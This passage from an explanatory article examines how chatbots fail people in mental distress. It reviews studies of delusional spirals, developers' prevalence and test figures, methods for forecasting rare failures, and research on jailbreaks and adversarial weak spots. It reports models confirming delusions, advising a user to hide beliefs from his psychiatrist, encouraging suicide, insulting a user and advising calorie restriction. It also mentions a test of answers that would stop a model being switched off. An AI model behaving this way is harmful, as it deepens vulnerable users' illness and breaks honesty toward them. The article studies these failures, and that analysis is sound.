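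The logs also suggest that spirals don't always happen in one enormous chat. The median conversation had only 14 messages, although a few extremely long ones raised the average to about 82. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may write both more messages and more romantic ones.

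Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to estimate who was influencing whom. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. The researchers fitted a statistical model that uses both speakers' earlier messages, whose influence fades over time, to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, its predictions became significantly worse, as one would expect if the chatbots were strengthening the users' beliefs as well as echoing them.

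A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect had a half-life of only about half a turn. A chatbot's delusional message affected its own later messages for much longer, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, while its influence on the user raised the odds by a little under 50%. This fits the precedent mechanism proposed for long conversations, in which a model stays consistent with what it has already written.

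The timing of messages is weaker evidence than an experiment. A worsening mania could drive a user's messages and, through them, the chatbot's, and part of that pattern would look like influence in the statistical model. The model that labelled each message also received the three before it, and may have been more likely to label a message delusional when those contained a delusion. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes and labelling errors could affect their results.

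### Five models in the same conversation

In December 2025, Nicholls and colleagues tested whether models that inherit a delusional conversation always continue it. In a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, one of the researchers had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot called itself Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation.

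The researchers then gave this history to five models as though each had written the chatbot's side, and added a new message from Lee, for example about hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist or stopping his medication. They repeated this with only the first 50 turns and with no history. Raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour, without knowing which model had written it.

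| Model | Average risk score (0–3) | Average safety score (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The conversation history made some models worse and others better. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without any history to 2.12 with all of it. Grok's was already 1.65 with no history, so it had little room to get worse. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50, and Claude's from 1.96 to 2.79, apparently because the earlier conversation made it clear that Lee was unwell. Both often apologised for the earlier replies, which they had not written, and urged him to talk to someone.

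Gemini often gave Lee protective advice while accepting his delusion. For example, it urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers so that he could go on cataloguing glitches. Given the full conversation history, it advised him not to tell his psychiatrist about his "Awakening". When shown afterwards that the conversation was a test, it accurately described how it had failed a man in crisis. So it had the relevant knowledge, but continuing the story kept it from using that knowledge in its replies.

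GPT-4o was also less flattering than its reputation suggests, averaging 1.00 for praise but 2.13 for accepting the delusion as true. The researchers used the original 2024 version, which preceded the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A classifier trained to detect gushing compliments would have missed many of its failures.

The researchers used a single invented conversation and collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message. They repeated two of the 200 combinations five times and got largely consistent answers, although one of Grok's five extra replies hedged where the others encouraged suicide. The gap between the two groups of models is too large to be due to sampling, but the exact scores could easily change with a different story. More importantly, a model can be given 116 turns in which it appears to agree with the user and still disagree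 in its next reply.

Simulated conversations in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) also suggest that the problem comes from the delusional belief itself. When smaller open-source models validated a user's feelings in a delusional conversation, 73–81% of those turns were unsafe, compared with 28–38% in matched conversations with a user who was distressed but not delusional. The models seem to have learned to show kindness by agreeing, which does less harm when a user says she is lonely than when she says her neighbours are transmitting her thoughts.

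Newer models also look better on real conversations, but by less than a comparison with the original replies suggests. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported harm, with the model under test writing the reply at each point. Every model showed fewer delusional and sycophantic behaviours than the original logs, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of those logs. The researchers had picked excerpts in which things went wrong, so a second attempt by the same model was bound to look better on average. New models should therefore be compared with the rerun of GPT-4o. The original product may also have had memories and instructions that the test left out.

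All the models still showed some of the behaviours, and larger or newer ones were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 endorsed or encouraged delusions more often when it read more of the preceding conversation, although GPT-5.2 had done the opposite with Lee. A crisis may be harder to recognise in a real conversation history than in one that a psychologist wrote to escalate.

### Would these people have become ill anyway?

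Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that a machine with invisible wires was controlling them, and later patients believed they were receiving messages from the radio and television. These delusions are not evidence that radio causes psychosis. Over 900 million people use ChatGPT, and many thousands of them would have a first psychotic episode in any given year even if it had no effect on their risk. Some would be using it at the time and would mention it in their accounts.

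Three hundred reports to an organisation that people contact because they blame a chatbot can't show that psychosis has become more common. A clean medical history doesn't prove that a chatbot caused the psychosis either, since everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode. Torres was apparently already using ketamine, which can itself produce feelings of unreality.

The objection is weaker if the question is how the chatbot affected an illness, whatever started it. Unlike a radio, a chatbot replies, and if the reports are right, one advised Torres to take more of a drug and to leave the people most likely to notice that something was wrong. He might have become ill anyway, but it is much less likely that he would have done those particular things at that moment. Mehta and colleagues note that many people hold odd beliefs without needing treatment, and that a delusion's seriousness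 depends on how firmly and constantly someone holds it and how much distress it causes. A chatbot that returns to the belief every evening could plausibly affect all of these.

Nobody disputes that Wan had epilepsy, and people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medicine. To link her death to ChatGPT, her parents need to show that if it had answered differently, she would not have stopped taking her medicine, or would have gone back to it or to a doctor when the symptoms began. A transcript can show that this is likely, particularly if she asked whether to continue without it and the chatbot told her to, but it can't show what she would have done otherwise.

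Flatly contradicting a delusion often does not help, which also makes it harder to blame agreement. If a chatbot had told Brooks he was wrong, he might have argued with it for a month or switched to another. This is a stronger argument against crude fixes than against the charge of sycophancy. When asked to write a letter explaining the simulation to Lee's family, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted one in which Lee told them he was frightened and needed support. It is unknown whether real people in Lee's state would send such a letter.

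It would be unethical to give some people a chatbot that encourages delusions in order to study the effect. But a developer could learn nearly as much by releasing a less sycophantic model to a random half of users a few weeks early, then comparing how often signs of delusion appear in the two groups' later conversations. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than they already had. If users agreed to link their medical records, researchers could also compare hospital admissions, though they would need an enormous number of volunteers to detect a difference in something so rare.

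Researchers outside the companies have to rely on comparing cases before and after a model changed. Reports of delusions linked to GPT-4o were rare for about a year after its release and became frequent after updates made it more sycophantic, as one would expect if sycophancy contributed to the delusions. But journalists had also begun to write about such cases, and people who read the articles recognised themselves or a relative in them, which may have increased reports. Records of psychiatric admissions would be less sensitive to publicity, and researchers could also check whether cases changed after GPT-4o was retired in 2026.

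## How often ordinary conversations go wrong

Most of the conversations described so far became public because something went wrong in them. Users posted screenshots, families found the chats on a relative's devices, and researchers collected logs from people who had reported harm. These cases show what can happen but not how often. Measuring that requires access to all conversations, including the uneventful ones, and only the developers have it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures from their own traffic, but they counted different things.

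### What to divide by

Suppose a chatbot has a million users in a given week, and each has ten conversations of five turns, for a total of 10 million conversations and 50 million replies. A thousand of the users are in a crisis, and the chatbot gives 100 of them one dangerous reply each. There are at least four correct ways to state how often it failed: once per 500,000 replies, once per 100,000 conversations, once per 10,000 users, or once per 10 users in a crisis.

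| Share of | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 in 50 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| All conversations | 100 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| All weekly users | 100 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Users in a crisis | 100 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

A company would probably prefer to quote the first row, while a plaintiff's lawyer would probably prefer the last. The last row is the most useful for somebody worried about a suicidal relative, but it is the hardest to fill in because someone first has to identify which users are in crisis. It also leaves out people like Eugene Torres, who were not in crisis when they began talking to the chatbot.

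The share of users in a crisis, 1 in 1,000 in the example, is not a failure rate. People become suicidal or psychotic for many reasons, and 900 of the thousand users in crisis received no dangerous reply.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

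The shares of messages are smaller than the shares of users, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. The two suicide figures measure different things, because only the one for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These are counts of people in trouble, and they don't show how ChatGPT responded to them.

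Such figures are easy to get wrong. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German news site heise online, reported that 0.15% of weekly conversations, or 1.2 million, concerned suicide or self-harm. The 0.15% was a share of users. If every user has ten conversations a week, and each affected user has only one on these subjects, the share of conversations is 0.015%. The article also took OpenAI's claim that an update had cut bad replies by 65–80% to mean that more than 20% of replies still fell short. But an 80% cut leaves a fifth of the earlier bad replies, which could be a tiny share of all replies.

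OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in method can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 100 in every million messages (0.01%) show real signs of psychosis. A classifier catches 90 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the other messages, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. A company that counted every flag would report 0.11%, eleven times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it doesn't say how much it corrected its estimates for them.

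### Test scores before and after retraining

OpenAI also published figures on how well ChatGPT replies to people in distress. For each of the three areas, it assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations and used an automatic grader to check whether the model's replies complied with the company's guidelines. On the conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 27%, and the version released in October after retraining scored 92%. The scores rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

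OpenAI made the new tests hard by basing them on cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A model that handles most conversations well can therefore still score low on them. The 27% score does not mean that ChatGPT failed nearly three quarters of the people who showed signs of psychosis that August. OpenAI cautions in both documents that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

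Choosing the test cases in this way also exaggerates the improvement, as with the replayed excerpts in DelusionEval. OpenAI's estimates for real use suggest that this happened to some extent. Failures on the psychosis test fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but the company estimates that they fell by 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 94% on the test and about 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, the figures were close, at 61% on the test and 65% in real use.

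To estimate that the failure rate fell by 65%, OpenAI needed some estimate of the rate in real use before and after the update. It published neither, though the two rates would have been the best evidence in its post of how often ChatGPT fails people in distress.

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the area. But the clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of the replies. A score of 92% therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, as the grader applies them, and a psychiatrist might well object to some of the replies that passed.

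Some of the gains did not last. OpenAI described the tests and risks of the next version, GPT-5.1, in a document called a system card. The company reported that the October model scored 94.4% on the mental health test and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 88.3%, so the failure rate more than doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, improved on its predecessor's 46.6% but still scored only 68.4%.

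Some of the older scores also changed. The August model scored 50.7% for emotional reliance in the October addendum but 68.8% in the new card. Since the model was the same, OpenAI presumably changed the test or the grader, so readers can compare scores within a card but not between cards.

The two sets of figures can't be combined into a reliable estimate of how many people ChatGPT fails. If 560,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania and ChatGPT fails in 8% of such conversations, it fails about 45,000 people a week. This could be far too high, because the 8% comes from conversations that OpenAI picked for their difficulty and some of the 560,000 people may be false alarms. It could also be far too low, because the test score doesn't account for how many replies a person receives. If only 1% of real replies were bad and each person received 20, about 18% of them, or 100,000 people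 a week, would get at least one bad reply.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has published a rate from real conversations, though for a narrower kind of failure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website during one week in December 2025. Models read the conversations through a system called Clio, and the researchers received only ratings and summaries of groups of similar cases.

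The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Excluding the malicious users makes the study slightly narrower than ordinary use, since a person with bad intentions can still ask for something plainly. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the remaining 110,233 conversations from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the rates on its website.

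| What the conversation could distort | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

The first row mainly measures what Claude did. A conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, for example by agreeing that a user with vague symptoms had a rare disease. The other two rows depend much more on what the user did, because they count people who regularly let Claude decide what was right or what to do next. A man who has Claude write every message to his girlfriend could count as a case of distorted action even if the messages are kind and he is happy with them. The first row's figure for severe distortion of beliefs, 1 in 1,300, is therefore the closest of the three to a failure rate,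 but it covers only one of the four kinds of failure, the confirmation of false beliefs.

The summaries of these conversations resemble the delusional spirals in the chat logs of people who reported harm. In one group, users took technical glitches and coincidences at work as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were pursuing them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users in another group believed they were prophets or gods. Claude seldom made up facts and most often agreed with what the user already believed. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

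The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of the sample, so the average depends heavily on what people use Claude for. If half the programmers switched to a rival product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if its behavior toward everyone else stayed the same.

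### Why "potential" is not harm

Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential" rather than actual disempowerment, because one can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values or does afterwards. They compare this with a visit to a doctor, who could do great harm because they know more than the patient and control access to medicine, but who usually helps.

The researchers also found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs, in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), or on Claude's instructions, in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a theory Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages Claude wrote, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me".

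About one in ten of the conversations rated moderate or severe for beliefs contained such signs. The true share is probably higher, since someone who ends a marriage on Claude's advice may never mention it to Claude afterward. But the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the classifier that found these signs.

Sharma and colleagues tested the main classifier more thoroughly, though still on only 50 conversations. Its rating matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good for a subjective judgement, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about the rarest category. Moderate distortion of beliefs was more than five times as common as severe distortion. If the classifier mistook one in ten moderate cases for severe ones and never the reverse, more than half of its severe cases would really be moderate, and the true rate would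 be closer to 1 in 3,000. If it also mistook some severe cases for moderate ones, the true rate would be higher than that. They advise against treating the figures as precise.

The researchers rated each conversation separately, so they could not track a belief that grew over weeks of short chats. This could be a serious gap, because most conversations in the logs from people who reported harm were short.

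Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At their rate, about 76,000 of those would involve severe distortion of beliefs. This should not be read as an estimate for ChatGPT. The researchers expect rates to differ between companies, because models behave differently and attract different people. Multiplying Claude's rate by OpenAI's number of distressed users would be even more misleading, because the rate is a share of all conversations and the number covers only people OpenAI had already identified as distressed.

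### A rising rate and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study changes over time the researchers instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

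The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model should change the rate almost at once. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude.

Another possible cause is a change in which conversations people rate. If 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about broken code, halving the complaints leaves 5 worrying conversations in 80. The worrying share then rises from 5% to about 6%, even though Claude treats nobody differently. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift from coding to personal matters can't explain all of the increase. But the mix of people who rate conversations could also have changed within each subject, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

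Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations rated moderate or severe for any of the three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with regret. It stayed above average when users had acted on a false belief, presumably because they still thought it was true. Developers may use such ratings to decide which replies to reward in training.

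The researchers found consistent patterns across all subjects, so the mix of subjects does not explain the higher approval. But each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious Claude.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will almost certainly miss them. Suppose a chatbot answers a harmless request with abuse once in every 10 million replies. A developer who checks 10,000 replies before release has only a 0.1% chance of seeing this happen. But if the chatbot then handles a billion messages a day, it will abuse about 100 people daily:

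1,000,000,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 100.

Tencent called Yuanbao's insults a low-probability anomaly. That could be perfectly true, and new screenshots would still keep appearing.

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes a very large sample. A developer who finds no failures in n randomly chosen replies can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, the developer would have to check about 30 million replies and find no failures.

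In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. Because a model's wording is partly random, the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a bad one the next time. An ordinary test, with one answer per question, would probably miss the bad one. The researchers call a question's chance of getting a bad answer its elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular bad answer.

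Most questions have a negligible elicitation probability, and a few risky ones often account for most of the danger. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. The researchers found that Q(n) grows in a regular way as n increases:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the test.

For example, suppose one question in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻³ chance. When n grew tenfold, the number in the exponent shrank from 4 to 3. According to the formula, each further tenfold increase will also shrink it to three quarters of its previous size, giving 2.25 for one question in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. Among 100,000 such questions, one should therefore get a bad answer about 2% of the time, although the worst question in a test of 1,000 got one only 0.1% of the time.

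The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one in particular.

The researchers tested the method mainly on questions from people seeking forbidden information. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, the researchers predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Only 34% of the predictions were too low, which is a more dangerous error for a developer than predicting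 too high.

One of their experiments is closer to ordinary use. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various personalities and everyday jobs in areas such as sales or medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, give the model more power or stop people from switching it off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical method. When no prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 14 points. The researchers note that a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it does in a real conversation.

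The method has not been proven at the scale of a popular chatbot. The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion messages means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but each forecast is based on only the ten riskiest questions in the sample, so a small error in the estimated constants would grow as the forecast extends to larger deployments.

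The method also assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test. That is a strong assumption for chatbots. Requests to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice grew so quickly that a test drawn from earlier messages would have contained few of them.

In a long conversation, the "question" is the whole context, including the chatbot's earlier replies. To forecast how often such conversations go wrong, someone would need to take a random sample of real ones, cut them off at various points and generate many replies to each, which a developer could do. Jones and colleagues did not include long conversations, self-harm or delusions in their experiments.

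### What the latest system cards show

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models rarely fail when a single message makes the danger clear. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of invented messages that clearly showed a risk of suicide or self-harm, such as a user in crisis asking for methods.

Scores for longer conversations have been much lower. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to the summary, updated graders caused the increase, so it is hard to tell how much of the 30-point gain came from better replies.

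By September 2026, Anthropic's published summaries mostly compared each new model with the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic had reported that Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour was in line with that of Opus 4.8, although Opus 5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky activity less dangerous). A series of such comparisons can hide a slow decline, because each step may be too small to notice.

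Anthropic found that another model from September, Claude Mythos 5.1, did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved the results. People who use the model through another company's product may not get those instructions, so they may unknowingly be using a less safe chatbot.

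OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in the same month, on difficult requests from real traffic and on attacks by human testers. It reported that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in serious cases where the danger becomes clear only from the wider context. The parents of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan allege failures in cases of this kind, so an improvement would be important, but the comparison does not show how often either model fails.

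These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). By the time outsiders have tested a model carefully, many users have moved on to another.

Independent researchers can still compare models, as Nicholls and colleagues and the DelusionEval researchers did. But both groups started with conversations that had already gone badly, so their results can't show how often an average conversation does.

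Outsiders can't draw a random sample of ChatGPT's conversations, see what OpenAI's classifiers flag as a sign of psychosis, or confirm that bad replies in real use fell by 65%. Users' privacy justifies some of these limits, but OpenAI could publish the failure rates behind its percentages without revealing any conversations. Anthropic has published the prompts and rating scales from its study, so other developers could apply them to their own traffic and report the results. With users' permission, outside clinicians could label a few thousand conversations, both flagged and unflagged, which would show how often a classifier raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases.

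## Whether these are adversarial weak spots reached by chance

A failure rate doesn't explain why a particular conversation went wrong. One possible explanation is adversarial fragility, meaning that an ordinary user accidentally reached a weak spot that an attacker could have found by searching.

1. Every current model has contexts in which its safeguards fail.
2. People have so many ordinary conversations with chatbots that some of these reach such a context without anyone searching for it.
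3. Weak spots therefore cause harm even where nobody looks for them.

If the first two steps are true, the third very probably is too. But even if the argument is sound, it shows only that such accidents happen, and they could account for only a few of the known failures. To explain Adam Raine's conversations or the delusional spirals this way, one would also have to show that those conversations reached weak spots by chance.

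### Does every model have weak spots?

The evidence for the first step is good. Jailbreaks that assigned a harmful character usually worked on the three models Lu and colleagues tested. Even the best scores developers publish, for single messages that make the danger obvious, are below 100%.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that post-training will always leave some weak spots. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one:

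P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊.

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good writers would give it, and α is the weight of the bad writer before the conversation starts. Post-training makes α very small. But every sentence in the context that sounds more like the bad writer moves some weight towards it. If such sentences raise the logarithm of the bad writer's odds by at least β on average, then a prompt of

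(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour, scored from −1 to 1, within ε of the level expected of the bad writer.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, reducing α helps little. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models. At β = 5, if a developer made the bad writer a million times less likely, an attacker would need to write fewer than three extra sentences (log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, and 13.8 / 5 ≈ 2.8). In their experiment on a 2023 Llama model, about three sentences were enough to reverse a trained behaviour.

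The proof assumes that a model is such a mixture, and it covers only the model, not the classifiers around it. It also requires a prompt written in the bad writer's style, which is a problem for the second step of the argument. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't write that way, so the mixture weights hardly change. Wolf and colleagues also show that the model's own good replies in a conversation shift weight back to the good writer, so a user has to write more to overcome them.

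### Can people reach them by accident?

Some weak spots are so far from anything people type that no amount of ordinary traffic would reach them, so they matter only if somebody is attacking. For example, certain attacks append a string of meaningless tokens to a request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token strings, whereas a billion messages a day for a century comes to fewer than 10¹⁴ messages.

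The second step therefore needs weak spots among the things people naturally write. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found some in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* They had one model answer harmful questions and another write plain questions to fit those answers, with no instruction to evade safeguards. They reported a success rate of 82% on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Since each original question could have up to 1,000 rewordings, this seems to be the share of questions for which at least one rewording worked. All the questions sought harmful information, so the result shows weak spots in plain language but not in innocent conversation.

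A weak spot is a context in which bad replies are common. Jones and colleagues describe such a context as having a high elicitation probability. A rare failure may also occur without a weak spot, because the randomness in a model's wording can produce an insult even in an ordinary context. Tencent could have told the two cases apart by giving Yuanbao the logged conversation another thousand times. If the insults had kept recurring, the programmer had found a weak spot. Otherwise he had probably just been unlucky, and there would have been no particular input to patch.

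### Random errors and nearby errors

The best-known theoretical link between accidental failures and those an attacker can find comes from research on images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied classifiers that name the object in a picture. To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, so one can add Gaussian noise to it by changing each number by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is less than half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest picture that the classifier gets wrong is at most

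−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve to its left.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. The small colour pictures in one of the test sets consist of 3,072 numbers, so a noisy copy typically lies about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. The classifier therefore handles 99% of random changes of about that size correctly, yet at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23, less than a twentieth of that distance. Random changes seldom point towards the nearest error, but an attacker can choose the direction.

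This happens because, with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie close to any flat boundary through their middle. A boundary that cuts off even 1% of them must pass close to most of the rest, and no other shape of error region stays further away. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the bound, to about 0.48.

The bound holds for any classifier. Ford and colleagues also found that real classifiers behaved much as if their boundaries were flat. One misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If its boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the original photograph, and a search found one at 0.189.

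The inequality implies that if a classifier makes random errors, an attacker can find errors nearby. Applying the weak-spot argument to ordinary failures depends on the reverse, that if an attacker can find errors, random use will also run into them. This doesn't follow, because an error region can pass close to every picture and still be so thin that noise almost never hits it. The calculation works in both directions only if the boundary is nearly flat, and Ford and colleagues found an exception, a classifier of handwritten digits whose training had made it better at resisting small attacks but no better at handling noise.

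Applied to chatbots, the result would instead support the claim that as long as ordinary conversations sometimes go wrong, a determined attacker will probably find a way to make them go wrong. That matters for security, but it doesn't explain why ordinary conversations go wrong.

Even this claim carries over to conversations only by analogy. The proof depends on Gaussian noise and on distances between pictures, but there is no standard measure of distance between two messages, and people's messages don't vary according to a Gaussian distribution. Adding noise to a picture of a panda also leaves the correct label unchanged, whereas replacing "my character" with "my brother" in a question about overdoses may completely change the safe answer. Users also choose each message in response to the last reply, while the noise doesn't depend on the model's output.

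There is reason for caution even with images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Resistance to artificial changes, such as noise and adversarial examples, predicted little or nothing about how well a classifier handled natural ones, such as photographs collected in a different way. Training against attacks did help with small differences between neighbouring video frames, though those classifiers were often less accurate overall. Only training on larger and more varied collections of pictures helped with several kinds of natural change.

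Ford and colleagues also found that training one classifier against attacks reduced its accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. If chatbots are similar, a developer who fixes weak spots to stop attackers can't assume that ordinary users will be safer.

### One remedy for jailbreaks and drift

Activation capping, which holds a model near its assistant character, helped with both jailbreaks and ordinary failures. This is the best evidence that the two have something in common. In one case study without a jailbreak, a user was withdrawing from other people and was too frightened to talk to anyone about a trauma. Qwen told the user, "I will be with you forever". With capping, it still offered comfort but suggested contact with others.

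Lu and colleagues tuned the cap on jailbreaks and then tested it on the case studies. It worked there too, which suggests that both kinds of failure involve the model leaving its assistant character.

But the fact that capping works in both cases doesn't prove they have the same cause, because capping keeps the model near the assistant whatever is moving it away. The jailbreak moved Qwen away in the first turn, while the user who confided in it did so gradually. The case studies were also designed to draw out worrying replies, so they can't show that people run into such replies by chance.

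The therapy-like conversations in the larger simulated set moved all three models away from the assistant persona, which is evidence against chance. If a kind of conversation moves models this reliably, people can reach these weak spots just by having that kind of conversation.

### Failures that cluster and recur

If people reached scattered weak spots by accident, failures should appear in every subject, roughly in proportion to the number of conversations about it. The distortion that Sharma and colleagues measured was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships. It also grew more common, fairly steadily, as signs of risk such as the user's vulnerability increased. Vulnerability was severe in about one conversation in 300. If weak spots are denser in some subjects than in others, the subject explains most of the risk, rather than chance.

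A chatbot can fail even on the one subject it was built for. Salmani and Lewis mention Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew after reports that it advised people recovering from eating disorders to restrict calories.

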